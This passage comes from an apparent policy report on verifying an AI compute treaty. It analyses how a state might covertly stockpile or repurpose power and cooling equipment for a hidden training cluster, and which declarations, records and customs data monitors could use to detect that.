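| Power transformer | Over 52 for most; 128 on average in mid-2025 | 38 weeks after talks open, or 38 weeks before, respectively |
| Backup generator | 100–105 | 10–15 weeks before talks open |
| Distribution transformer | 40–50 | 40–50 weeks after talks open |
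| Medium-voltage switchgear | Low 30s to 40; 80 at worst | 50 to nearly 60 weeks after talks open; 10 at worst |
| UPS | Low 30s to 40 | 50 to nearly 60 weeks after talks open |
| Chiller | 26–40 | 50–64 weeks after talks open |

A state could therefore wait to do most of its buying until the talks were in the news. It might have to order only power transformers and generators earlier, and a covert training cluster could probably do without generators because a training run can resume from its last saved copy after a power failure. On a timetable as slow as START's, a state could order everything after the talks opened and still have years to spare.

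The lead times for power transformers also include time spent waiting in a queue, which a government may be able to skip. Fayyaz puts the usual wait before the pandemic at 7 to 14 months, which gives a rough idea of how long it takes to design and build a unit when the factory has no large backlog. A government that could order a domestic factory to build its three transformers first might have them within that time. China is especially well placed to do this. Wylie (2026) notes in *Long Lead Equipment* that most of the long-lead equipment in Asia-Pacific data centers comes from Chinese factories. A state that imports its transformers would have to wait its turn or buy somebody else's cancelled order.

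Rystad expects factories to add nearly 200 GVA of transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026, which may shorten lead times for all buyers. A monitor therefore shouldn't assume that evaders will still have to plan years ahead.

### Reserved factory slots

The shortage has made it normal to buy equipment for a site that doesn't exist yet. According to pv magazine, some firms now pay a premium for production slots, which are reserved places in a factory's schedule, before they have chosen a site. *Chiller Lead Times Now Set the Construction Calendar* (2026), an article in the lifestyle magazine Resident that cites no sources, reports that chiller buyers do the same and that some developers sign framework agreements covering several future projects. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before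 it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

All this makes a hoarder hard to spot, because in 2026 any ambitious developer might order three power transformers without giving a delivery address.

But a buyer can't stay vague about the site for long. Manufacturers build only about 1.3 large power transformers per design, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a set of slides on the website of the grid operator PJM. The factory therefore needs the site's details before production starts. Until then, the monitor can leave the order open in its files, and a long queue gives it plenty of time to ask about the site. It can ask again when the unit ships.

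Reserving a slot also creates records. Wylie describes deposits and milestone payments that fall due long before installation, and says vendors increasingly favour customers with large, regular orders over smaller, lesser-known ones. A newly created front company would get a worse place in the queue than an established state utility, which would also attract less attention. Manufacturers also know roughly which industries their customers belong to. Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India's data centre boom* reports that data centers accounted for a fifth of ABB India's outstanding orders at the end of September.

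Hoarding can show up in market statistics if enough buyers do it. Many American utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers, the small cans on electricity poles, in 2022 and 2023. Demand then fell and lead times began to ease, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. Outsiders could see this stockpile, but it involved a whole industry. Three power transformers are about 1% of what a country adding 10 GW of data centers buys in a year, too few to have a noticeable effect on the order queue.

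### How long the equipment keeps

Each manufacturer sets its own storage terms, but the usual practice is fairly consistent, and most of it is about keeping out moisture.

The windings in an oil-filled power transformer have paper insulation, which weakens when it absorbs water. Manufacturers usually ship large units without oil to save weight, and fill the tank with dry air or nitrogen at slightly above atmospheric pressure so that damp air can't leak in. This works for a few months, as long as someone checks the pressure. For longer storage, the manufacturer generally wants the owner to fill the tank with oil and test the oil regularly. A transformer kept this way can last for many years, and utilities hold spares for decades.

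Preserving an old power transformer is easier than finding a use for it, because most designs are nearly unique. A buyer who stockpiles one needs to know the covert site's grid voltage in advance or pay extra for a unit that can handle several voltages.

Distribution transformers are much easier to store. They come in sealed tanks and can stand outdoors for years, as thousands do in utility yards. Pereira counts more than 80,000 configurations, which makes it hard for a utility to find a replacement but isn't a problem for someone buying 48 identical units for one project.

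Switchgear needs to be stored indoors, and the owner has to keep power running to the small cabinet heaters that prevent condensation. After several years, the grease in the circuit breakers can stiffen, so technicians need to service them before use. The electronic relays that control the breakers may also need new software.

A chiller normally leaves the factory with a charge of refrigerant or nitrogen. While it is in storage, its owner has to check for leaks and drain the water tubes so that they don't freeze or corrode. Bearings in chillers and pumps can be damaged by standing still, so someone should turn the shafts every few weeks. After a year or more in storage, a chiller usually needs an inspection before it starts.

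Batteries keep worst of all the equipment that might be stockpiled. Lead-acid batteries suffer permanent damage unless they are recharged about every six months, or more often in hot places. Lithium-ion batteries last longer if kept cool and partly charged, but they lose capacity with age even when unused. A hoarder would do best to buy batteries last, so a search for old ones would probably find little.

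A common warranty term is 12 months from start-up or 18 months from shipment, whichever ends first, so three-year-old stock has no warranty unless the buyer negotiated an extension. Manufacturers that agree to an extension generally want records of the storage checks, from which they can tell roughly what is in the warehouse. A government could do without the warranty, but it would still need people who know how to start up the equipment, and many of them work for the manufacturers or their dealers.

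### Space and cost for 120 MW

The footprints below are rough assumptions for crated or assembled equipment. They leave out racks, which come late in a project and often arrive with the chips.

| Equipment | Units | Area per unit | Total area | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer | 3 | 100 m² | 300 m² | Outdoors |
| Distribution transformer | 48 | 5 m² | 240 m² | Outdoors |
| Medium-voltage switchgear line-up | 3 | 25 m² | 75 m² | Indoors, heated |
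| UPS with batteries | 100 | 8 m² | 800 m² | Indoors, temperature-controlled |
| Backup generator | 40 | 50 m² | 2,000 m² | Outdoors |
| Coolant distribution unit | 100 | 2 m² | 200 m² | Indoors |
| Air-cooled chiller | 95 | 25 m² | 2,375 m² | Outdoors |

The total is about 6,000 m². Doubling it to leave room for cranes and forklifts gives 12,000 m², a bit less than two football pitches. Only about 2,000 m² of that has to be indoors. Generators and chillers take up nearly three quarters of the space, and a state that skipped the generators would need only 8,000 m². An image analyst might notice 95 identical chillers in an open yard, but the whole stockpile would fit inside an ordinary large distribution warehouse. Finding enough space would therefore not be an obstacle, and a monitor can't expect to find a stockpile by looking for unusually large buildings.

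The cost is a little harder to estimate. If a data center without its chips costs $11 million per megawatt of IT load, the example's 100 MW would cost $1.1 billion. Linesight puts long-lead equipment at 35–40% of a project's capital cost, which suggests a stockpile worth $385–440 million, roughly a seventh of the $3 billion that the chips would cost.

Holding the stockpile also costs about $40 million a year, if capital costs 8% a year and rent, guards and maintenance add another 2%. Rising equipment prices offset some of this. Linesight reports that the cost of long-lead equipment per megawatt has risen 50–60% since 2021, which is 8–10% a year over five years. A state that bought in 2021 would have roughly broken even. Since early 2024, prices have risen more slowly, by about 3–6% a year, which would cover only part of the holding cost. Either way, $40 million a year is unlikely to deter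 a government willing to hide $3 billion of chips.

### Warehouses and empty data centers

Stockpiling equipment in a warehouse saves a limited amount of time because the state still has to construct the data center building, which Global Data Center Hub estimates takes roughly two years, or about 104 weeks. If a state without a stockpile orders its equipment on the day construction starts, the slowest transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, so the site is ready after about two and a half years. With a stockpile, the site is ready after about two years. The stockpile saves 24 weeks, plus any time the state would have spent waiting for the generators to be installed, but its main benefit is hiding the orders.

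The state also still has to get power to the site, and stockpiled transformers don't help with that. Hitachi Energy's chief executive told Mint that data centers take one to three years to build, while the generation and transmission to support them can take around a decade.

The quicker option is to install all the power and cooling equipment before the agreement starts, but leave out the racks and chips. Crews would then only have to bring in, connect and test the racks and chips, which could take weeks or a few months. Keeping the data center empty might also be legal, since a building with 120 MW of power and cooling but no chips would not have to appear in the register that Scher and colleagues propose.

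An empty data center is much easier to find than a warehouse, though, because it leaves all the traces of construction. A utility would also notice a customer that had reserved 120 MW and used almost none of it. Idle transformers draw some power, but the example's units would draw well under 1 MW.

Many lawful developers build data centers with power and cooling before they find a tenant, so an empty one isn't proof of cheating. A monitor should require parties to declare such buildings and should visit them periodically. Warehouses need more attention because equipment stored in them leaves few other signs for a monitor to detect.

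### Whether a stockpile becomes obsolete

AI hardware changes so fast that old equipment might seem useless within a few years. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects another fourfold rise by 2027, according to a summary by Enlit, an energy-industry site. A power distribution unit bought for 20 kW racks can't feed a 120 kW rack, and a building designed for air cooling may have no pipes for liquid cooling.

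The change mostly affects equipment close to the chips. Higher density means fewer racks for the same power, but 120 MW of computers still needs about 120 MVA of transformers and gives off about 120 MW of heat. Power transformers, medium-voltage switchgear and most distribution transformers would remain useful, even for Nvidia's 800-volt design. Chillers would too, although newer liquid-cooled servers can often run on warmer water and need less chilling. UPS units, coolant distribution units and the power distribution equipment near the racks are the most likely to become outdated. Most of these have lead times under a year and ordinary commercial uses, so a state could buy them later with little risk.

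According to Resident, changing the rack density or cooling after ordering chillers can force costly revisions. Commercial developers have more reason to worry about this than the operators of a covert site, because a cloud company with an inefficient building loses money to its competitors, and a covert site has no competitors.

An agreement might also prevent a state from getting newer chips. If monitors control all new chip production, a state building in secret has to rely on chips it hid before the agreement, and it can buy power and cooling equipment to match them. Those chips will need the same equipment in ten years as they do now. If the state does get newer chips, its stockpiled transformers and chillers, at least, become more useful. At the rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, chips three years newer would provide about four times as much computing power from the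 same 120 MW.

A monitor can't wait for a stockpile to go out of date. Batteries and rack equipment lose their value in a few years, but transformers, the hardest items to buy secretly once an agreement takes effect, could still be useful decades from now.

### What a baseline declaration can fix

The obvious response to stockpiling is to ask each party to declare the equipment it already has. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the register of chip clusters lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available. A baseline declaration for power equipment could work the same way. It could cover only power transformers and perhaps medium-voltage switchgear to keep the list manageable, but it should include units in storage as well as those in use.

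The declaration should also include units on order. The example country adds 750 power transformers a year after exports. If the average lead time is 128 weeks, about 1,850 units would be on order when the agreement starts. If the declaration covered only equipment that had already arrived, and purchase monitoring covered only new orders, all 1,850 could enter the country without being recorded by either.

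The declaration helps even though a state that is hoarding transformers will leave them out of it. Any undeclared transformer found later is a violation, whatever its purpose, like an unapproved item under Iran's procurement channel.

Physical evidence sometimes exposes a false declaration. In 1992, North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and the radioactive decay in them suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had found that the declaration was false, but they still did not know how much plutonium was missing.

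An electrical transformer's nameplate normally shows its manufacturer, serial number and year, so an inspector who finds an undeclared unit can trace it to a factory and ask who bought it. With plutonium, inspectors can date samples by their radioactive decay, which can reveal that some material is missing. They have no equivalent test to show that transformers are missing if they find no undeclared units.

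If the draft's 120-day deadline for registering chips also applied to transformers, a party would have four months to move them before declaring them. Two other rules in the draft would help if negotiators extended them to power equipment. Parties must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken or surplus chips count as working ones until someone certifies their destruction. The second rule would stop a party from writing off three good transformers as scrap just before the count.

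Scher and colleagues also discuss registering chip clusters in stages, with the largest in the first 10 days and smaller ones later. They concede that this might give states more opportunities to hide chips. A staged approach looks better for power equipment, because power transformers are few and hard to move. Parties could declare transformers within 10 days and take longer to declare everything else.

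### How far back the records should go

A look-back period is the time before the agreement for which parties must also hand over purchase records. The monitor can use these records to check the opening stock against old orders and deliveries, so a state can't hide a transformer just by buying it before the signing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 but requires its parties to declare any transfers of chemical weapons, and any production facilities they have had, since 1 January 1946. Scher and colleagues note that parties have declared 97 production facilities. This precedent shows that governments will accept a duty to account for half a century of their past, though it doesn't prove that their declarations were complete.

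Old records can be very useful when a state cooperates. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, IAEA inspectors checked its declared stock of nuclear material against years of operating records from its plants. In 1992 the agency reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. The following year, South Africa revealed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The inspectors had been right about the material, but South Africa hadn't told them about its use in weapons.

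The look-back period for AI data centers can be much shorter. If an agreement took effect at the start of 2027, a five-year period would reach back to January 2022, eleven months before the release of ChatGPT, when few governments had any reason to expect limits on AI. The period should cover every unit delivered from January 2022 onward, regardless of when the buyer ordered it. With a 128-week lead time, that would include some units ordered in mid-2019.

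The extra work is manageable for power transformers. Over five years, the example country would have added 3,750 units. If the monitor could not match 3% of them to a site, it would have about 110 legitimate units to check along with the three hidden ones. A few inspection teams could visit them all within months and would have to do so only once.

The method is much less effective for smaller equipment. Five years of American records would contain 7.5 to 10 million distribution transformers, and 3% of those is at least 225,000. Chillers probably fall in between, since a monitor could limit its search to buyers of dozens of identical units. A look-back can therefore expose a stockpile for one large site with its own substation, but it would be much less likely to reveal equipment for small sites that connect to existing lines.

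Missing records also limit how far back purchases can be traced. American export rules generally require exporters to keep records for only five years, and companies in other countries may keep them for less time. Manufacturers have reason to keep design and test files for power transformers much longer, because they need them for repairs. Like current sales records, those files are most trustworthy when the manufacturer is outside the country under suspicion.

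### Equipment that nobody has switched on

A manufacturer's files can also show whether a unit is in use. Large transformers, switchgear and chillers go through commissioning, a series of tests before they enter service. The manufacturer's engineers often attend, partly to protect the warranty. A monitor could compare serial numbers in the sales records with those in the commissioning records and list every unit that the manufacturer sold but nobody started up.

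Equipment in a warehouse would be on that list because it has never needed commissioning. So would utilities' spare transformers, equipment for delayed projects and units that an independent contractor commissioned without telling the manufacturer. A monitor could remove most of these by asking owners for nameplate photographs and then visiting a sample of the units. The remaining units would be a much better place to start than the full list of sales.

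The comparison is less helpful for an empty data center, because its equipment has already passed all the tests, but the commissioning report does include an address. A monitor learns the least about resold units, since the manufacturer may know only the original buyer, and cancelled orders and refurbished equipment are traded heavily during a shortage.

### Starting the count before the talks

Even without a treaty, an exporting country could require its manufacturers to report and keep records of each power transformer's serial number, buyer and destination. This would cost little, but it would only be useful if it started early, because a state can order most of the equipment for a covert site after negotiations open and receive it before they finish.

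Governments may collect some of this information for other reasons. In August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the American power system. *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, a brief from the American research institute RAND, recommends collecting more detailed trade data on transformers and requiring reports on how key equipment is sourced and handled. These measures are meant to prevent shortages, but a future monitor could use the same records to estimate much more accurately how much equipment was already in stock when an agreement took effect.

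Two of RAND's other proposals would make the monitor's job harder. It suggests strategic reserves of critical components, which would give governments a lawful reason to stockpile transformers. It also proposes more standardized equipment, which would help utilities replace failed transformers but would also let a hoarder buy one without knowing where it will be installed. A monitor could accommodate both proposals if the reserves were in the baseline declaration and inspectors could count them.

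If negotiators announce that records will count from a future date, such as next January, they give anyone planning to stockpile a reason to buy before then. A date that has already passed does not create this incentive. The first public step could be to ask manufacturers to keep all their files from 2022 onwards. Manufacturers could do this before anyone had agreed on what the treaty would limit.

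## What earlier stockpiling ahead of export controls revealed

Chinese companies have stockpiled chips and chipmaking tools several times since 2018 because they expected the United States or its allies to stop selling to them. These are the closest observed cases, and they give a rough idea of how much buyers who expect a restriction can get and how soon outsiders notice.

### Huawei before the 2020 rule

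In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List, which meant that sellers needed a licence to send it American goods. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains that Intel and other American firms kept selling chips to Huawei because they made many of those chips outside the United States. A second rule, in May 2020, covered foreign factories that used American technology. Wccftech's *TSMC Breaks Silence On Reports It Shipped Advanced AI Chips* notes that these factories still had 120 days to ship orders Huawei had already placed.

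MSPoweruser's *Huawei stockpiled two years worth of 'most important' US chips*, which relies on the Japanese business publication Nikkei, reports that Huawei started stockpiling in late 2018, soon after police in Canada arrested its chief financial officer. By May 2019, Huawei had 6 to 12 months' supply of key parts, according to Notebookcheck. A year later, it had enough Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips for one and a half to two years, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020).

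The buying is visible in Huawei's *2019 Annual Report*. Inventories rose 73% in a year, from 96.5 billion to 167.4 billion yuan, while revenue rose 19%. If inventories had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have ended the year about 52 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) lower. MSPoweruser counted the whole 167.4 billion as stockpiling spending, which overstates it about threefold. Finished products make up about 21 billion of the 52 billion and raw materials only about 16 billion, so not all of it is chips.

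Huawei bought heavily again before the September 2020 cut-off. Its main chip manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, raised output of a base-station chip from late 2019 and shipped more than two million. TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020) says this was enough to last through at least 2021. TSMC noticed the surge, but its executives wondered at one point whether they had simply underestimated world demand for 5G, according to CnTechPost's *TSMC reportedly helped Huawei stockpile 2 million 5G base station chips* (2020).

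Yet inventories in Huawei's *2020 Annual Report* were only 0.2% higher than a year earlier. Anyone comparing the two year-end figures would have missed the rush, perhaps because Huawei had used up other stock. Less prominent figures in the accounts changed much more. Advance payments to suppliers tripled to 8.8 billion yuan, and the sum set aside for losses on purchase contracts that Huawei couldn't cancel rose from 4.5 billion to 15.4 billion. Huawei explains that it might be unable to use some of the parts it had committed to buy, presumably because it could no longer get the chips that went with them.

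Huawei's operating cash flow also fell 61.5% in 2020. Barrett (2021), in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*, blames the stockpiling, while Huawei cites research spending, depreciation and a drop in unpaid bills. These explanations overlap, because Huawei probably paid for some of its 2019 stockpile in 2020. Its unpaid bills to suppliers grew by 41 billion yuan in 2019, while it was building up stock, and shrank by 61 billion in 2020.

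Not all the stock lasted as long as the base-station chips. An analyst quoted by Barrett expected Huawei's phone chips to run out in the first half of 2021. A few chips lasted far longer. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* describes a laptop teardown that found a TSMC-made processor with a packaging date in late August 2020, just before the cut-off. AJOT described the processor as three years old.

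### Chipmaking tools in 2023 and 2024

The rush for chipmaking tools was much larger, and outsiders learned about it mainly from Chinese customs figures. The United States had restricted some tools in October 2022, and its allies were preparing their own restrictions. In March 2023, the Dutch government announced that it would restrict more machines from ASML, the dominant maker of the lithography equipment that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The licensing rules took effect in September, so buyers had about six months' notice. They had less warning of the next American rules, which Abachy says took effect a month after they were announced that October.

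China's imports of chip-making tools rose 14% in 2023 to almost $40 billion (Tsui, 2024, *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports*). Mobile World Live reports that imports from January to July fell from $21.6 billion in 2022 to $18 billion in 2023, which suggests that the 2023 increase came after July. Imports for the same months of 2024 reached $25.9 billion.

The 14% rise implies that China imported about $35 billion of tools in 2022. On that estimate, imports in the first seven months of 2023 were about a sixth lower than a year earlier, while imports in the last five months were more than 60% higher, rising from about $13 billion to about $22 billion. October imports alone rose from $2.4 billion in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, according to Cao.

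The comparison year matters just as much. The figure for the first seven months of 2024 was 44% higher than in the same period of 2023 but only 20% higher than in 2022, because early 2023 was unusually weak.

Broader trends make stockpiling a more plausible cause of the surge. China's total imports fell 5.5% in 2023, according to The Edge Singapore's *China buys near-record US$40 bil of chip gear to beat US curbs*, and worldwide spending on chip factories and equipment was falling in the first half of 2024. Analysts could also check the surge against sellers' data. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, points to ASML's quarterly results and total Dutch exports. Each machine costs tens of millions of euros, so a few dozen extra sales can noticeably raise a country's exports.

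None of these figures show how many of the machines went into storage. Chinese chipmakers were also building factories, and they probably installed many of the tools right away. Tools aren't used up the way chips are. A machine bought in 2023 can make chips for many years if its owner can get spare parts, so in this respect tools are a better model for transformers than Huawei's chips.

### Memory and H20 chips

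High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Chinese companies began buying more of it in early 2024, and in the first half of that year China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024). The United States imposed controls on HBM that December. CSIS, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, dates the first leak of the plan to August, while IFP, an American think tank, says it leaked nearly six months before the controls. Either way, Huawei had time to acquire about a year's supply of HBM.

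Buying sped up as the deadline approached. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* cites a report that Chinese companies bought seven million Samsung HBM chips, likely worth over $1 billion, in the month before the controls took effect. SamMobile (2025) reported that the Chinese stockpiles were running out by October 2025, ten months after the cut-off, which is roughly consistent with a year's supply.

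Nvidia designed the H20 AI processor to sell in China under earlier export controls. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing in 2024 for a ban that came in April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* estimates that they built up about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply.

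That figure may be too high. TechNode (2025) reports that the three companies ordered $12 billion of H20s but that it was unclear how many had arrived before the ban. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* puts orders from Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2025 at $16 billion or more. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* calculates that Nvidia's quarterly revenue from China had averaged about $4.3 billion. But Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia expected to lose $10.5 billion of revenue over two quarters because of the ban and wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold stock. Nvidia therefore probably never delivered many of the chips ordered in the rush. Washington agreed in July 2025 to allow sales again, too soon to show how long the Chinese companies' stockpiles would have lasted.

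There was also an innocent explanation for some of the orders. techpartner.news' *Chinese firms order US$16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips* (2025) cites an earlier Reuters report of a surge in H20 orders in February, which Reuters attributed to demand for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Outsiders knew the buyers, the seller and the product, but they couldn't say how much of the surge was stockpiling.

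### Warning time and the size of the stock

| Purchase | Time to buy | Amount | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| American server and network chips (Huawei) | About 18 months to May 2020 | 18–24 months' use | Unclear |
| TSMC base-station chips (Huawei) | About 10 months to September 2020 | Over 2 million | At least through 2021, by a forecast at the time |
| Chipmaking tools | About 6 months before the Dutch rules; 1 month before the American ones | Over 60% above the previous year in late 2023 | Tools stay in use for years |
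| HBM | About 11 months, including 4–6 after the leak | A year's supply for Huawei | Running out after 10 months |
| H20 | Up to a year | Up to a year's supply | Ban too short to tell |

In these cases, buyers with about a year to prepare ended up with roughly a year's supply. A company that normally uses one unit a month and buys *k* units a month for *T* months finishes with *(k − 1) × T* months' supply. MSPoweruser describes Huawei ordering 150 units for every 100 it needed, which would have produced only nine months' supply in 18 months. To reach 18 to 24 months' supply in that time, Huawei had to buy at 2 to 2.3 times its normal rate, at least for the most important chips.

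Slow rule-making gives buyers time to stockpile, just as a long warning does. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H800 complied with the October 2022 controls while matching the performance of the H100, which the controls banned. The Commerce Department realized its mistake within a month but didn't ban the H800 until October 2023. DeepSeek says it later trained its V3 model on H800s.

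Factory capacity can limit a stockpile even when buyers have the money and are still allowed to take delivery. Huawei ordered 15 million of TSMC's most advanced chips before the 2020 cut-off but received only 8.8 million, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. If a country tried to double its transformer purchases during a shortage, most of the extra orders would go unfilled. But a hidden 120 MW cluster needs only three power transformers. Warning time limits how many such clusters a state can equip, though the first requires only enough time for delivery.

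Grace periods in an agreement need particular care, because a delay before monitoring starts would let transformers already on order arrive unrecorded. The 120-day grace period after May 2020 gave TSMC time to deliver, whereas the H20 ban had no similar period and left Nvidia holding billions of dollars of chips.

### What customs totals miss

The tool surge was visible in customs data because it was large compared with normal trade. The HBM purchases were much harder to see. China imported $385 billion of chips in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post, so a $1 billion purchase was less than 0.3% of the total. Imports normally vary by far more than that. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, chip imports fell 15.4% in 2023 as companies ran down stocks, and the 2024 total was still below those of 2021 and 2022.

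A stockpile of transformers could go unnoticed in import totals just as easily. The example country used earlier imports 500 power transformers a year. If that number also varies by 15% in an ordinary year, the variation is 75 transformers, enough for 25 clusters of 100,000 H100s each. An annual customs total might therefore give some warning of a national programme to equip dozens of hidden sites, but it wouldn't reveal purchases for just one site.

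Narrower customs categories help. The international customs code separates liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA from smaller ones, so a monitor could count the 80 MVA units without including millions of small ones. Monthly figures also help, as the tool imports showed. Neither identifies the factory, warehouse or data center that received the goods.

The bigger drawback may be that customs data comes too late. Customs officers record a transformer when it crosses the border, which can be more than two years after the order, and by then the state already has it. Reuters reported the H20 surge two months before the ban because its sources knew about the orders. A monitor that wants early warning needs similar information about orders from manufacturers.

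### Where the comparison fails

Chinese buyers who stockpiled before the controls took effect were mostly acting legally and had little reason to hide. Employees and suppliers talked to reporters, Huawei published audited accounts, and Nvidia had to explain its losses to investors. Huawei may have been a partial exception, since CSIS suspects it bought some of its HBM through shell companies even before the December controls, according to TrendForce. Buying transformers before an AI agreement would also be legal, so the purchases might be just as open, but a state planning to cheat would try much harder to conceal the transformers' purpose.

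Company accounts would also reveal less. A stockpile of power and cooling equipment for 120 MW would cost an estimated $385–440 million, less than 2% of the value of Huawei's inventories at the end of 2019. A large state utility could hold that much equipment without its accounts looking unusual.

Each of the chip cases involved only a few important sellers, such as TSMC, Samsung, Nvidia and ASML. A monitor who could see their order books would have seen most of the purchases. Many more companies make transformers and chillers, and a buyer can split its orders among them.

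Most importantly, the Chinese companies were importing goods that China could not make for itself, or not well enough. Outsiders know much less about what China makes at home. TechNode, for example, reports only a rough minimum for how many Ascend AI chips Huawei could produce (750,000) and gives no count of actual deliveries. Transformers are a much more mature technology, and Chinese factories already export them in large numbers. A transformer that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese site creates no customs record.

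Export figures are unlikely to reveal it either. China sent the United States more than 8,000 high-power transformers in ten months of 2025, so withholding three would reduce that total by less than 0.04%.

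## Converting crypto mines and industrial power connections

A state that hasn't stockpiled transformers can instead take over a site where they were installed years ago. Bitcoin mines, aluminium smelters, steelworks and abandoned factory projects may all have a large power supply. Converting one to house AI chips often avoids the need to order power transformers, the order that monitors can trace most easily. American companies have converted such sites openly since 2024, and their accounts and their utilities' records show in some detail what companies save by converting a site and what they still have to buy.

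### What the old site already has

A bitcoin mine is a building full of specialized computers that make huge numbers of guesses for a chance to earn new bitcoins. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners look for cheap power in bulk and install the equipment to receive it. Russell Cann, chief development officer of the large American miner Core Scientific, says in CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Are Pivoting to AI to Survive* (2024) that the company mostly builds its sites from the substation down to the chip. Core Scientific owned 1,600 MW of heavy electrical infrastructure at the time.

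A mine of the right size therefore has the power transformers, medium-voltage switchgear and at least some of the distribution transformers that the 120 MW cluster needs. It also has land, a utility contract and years of large electricity bills, so high power use there would not look unusual.

A smelter's connection is usually bigger. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so 120 MW corresponds to about 75,000 tonnes a year, and many smelters produce several times that. But a data center can't use some of the equipment. Smelting needs direct current at hundreds of thousands of amperes, which comes from special transformers joined to rectifiers. In some smelters those units connect straight to the grid voltage, so anyone converting the site would still have to buy ordinary power transformers. At steelworks with electric arc furnaces, the transformer beside the furnace is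 also too specialized to reuse, but a data center could use the one that supplies medium voltage to the whole works.

Factories vary the most in power capacity. One that never opened may have a very large substation or barely enough power for lighting, and it has no history of heavy electricity use that would make a data center's consumption look normal.

Buyers now pay a lot for sites that already have a power connection. In August 2026, Core Scientific paid $444.3 million for a company with a substation, power agreements for up to 440 MW and about 40 acres next to Core Scientific's site in Muskogee, Oklahoma, according to *A Bitcoin Miner Sold 3,374 BTC and Kept Just 32* in the newsletter In Bitcoin We Trust. That is about $1 million per megawatt before any work on a data center. Core Scientific was mostly paying to avoid a wait, since a new transmission line takes four to eight years in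 an advanced economy, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in the newsletter.

### A mine compared with an AI hall

Cann says the two kinds of building can look the same from outside. The table compares their interiors. The rack figures assume 20 mining machines of 3.5 kW each on one set of shelves, and four air-cooled H100 servers in one rack.

| | Bitcoin mine | AI hall |
|---|---|---|
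| Power per rack | About 70 kW | About 40 kW with air-cooled H100s; about 120 kW for newer racks |
| Cooling | Fans, or tanks of non-conducting fluid | Air conditioning, or liquid piped to the chips |
| Backup | Usually none | Batteries, UPS and generators |
| Network | An ordinary internet connection | About 600 miles of fibre for 32,000 GPUs |
| Building cost per MW | $0.5–0.75 million | $10–12 million |

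Mining shelves can draw more power than a rack of older AI servers, so power density is a smaller obstacle than it appears. Newer racks need higher-capacity power distribution and weigh more. Nvidia's 72-chip rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, or roughly two tonnes per square metre of floor it covers. A ground-level concrete slab can normally carry that, but an upper storey may not.

Cooling and networking require much more work. Mining machines tolerate warm, dusty outside air and need very little data, whereas AI chips training a model together exchange data constantly. In Bitcoin We Trust cites a CoreWeave securities filing that gives a figure for fibre use. If fibre grows in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would need almost 1,900 miles of it. Neither a mine nor a smelter would normally order that much, but the order would look strange only because of its delivery address.

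By Cann's figures, an entire crypto mine costs 4% to 7.5% as much as an AI hall of the same power. Someone converting a mine therefore still has to buy more than nine tenths of the facility by value. Conversion saves little money, so its value to an evader depends on which orders it makes unnecessary.

### Core Scientific's conversions for CoreWeave

Starting in 2024, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, hired Core Scientific to convert several crypto mines. Data Center Dynamics reports that one option in the deal was for 120 MW of IT load at a single site. That is slightly larger than the running example, whose 120 MW includes cooling. Core Scientific (2026) reports that the company was billing for 437 MW of converted and new capacity by mid-July 2026, compared with about 590 MW planned for CoreWeave by early 2027.

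The best-documented conversion is in Denton, Texas. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) dates each stage from satellite images and company statements:

| Date | Months since work began | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| May 2025 | 7 | 8 MW |
| December 2025 | 14 | 67 MW |
| February 2026 | Almost 16 | 131 MW |
| July 2026 | 20 | 262 MW |

The February stage closely matches the running example, because Epoch estimates that the site then held 126,000 H100-equivalents. That stage took almost 16 months, a useful saving over the roughly two years an entirely new data center takes. The owner had hoped to finish the whole project in December 2025, according to the state record, Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024), but it ran about six months late.

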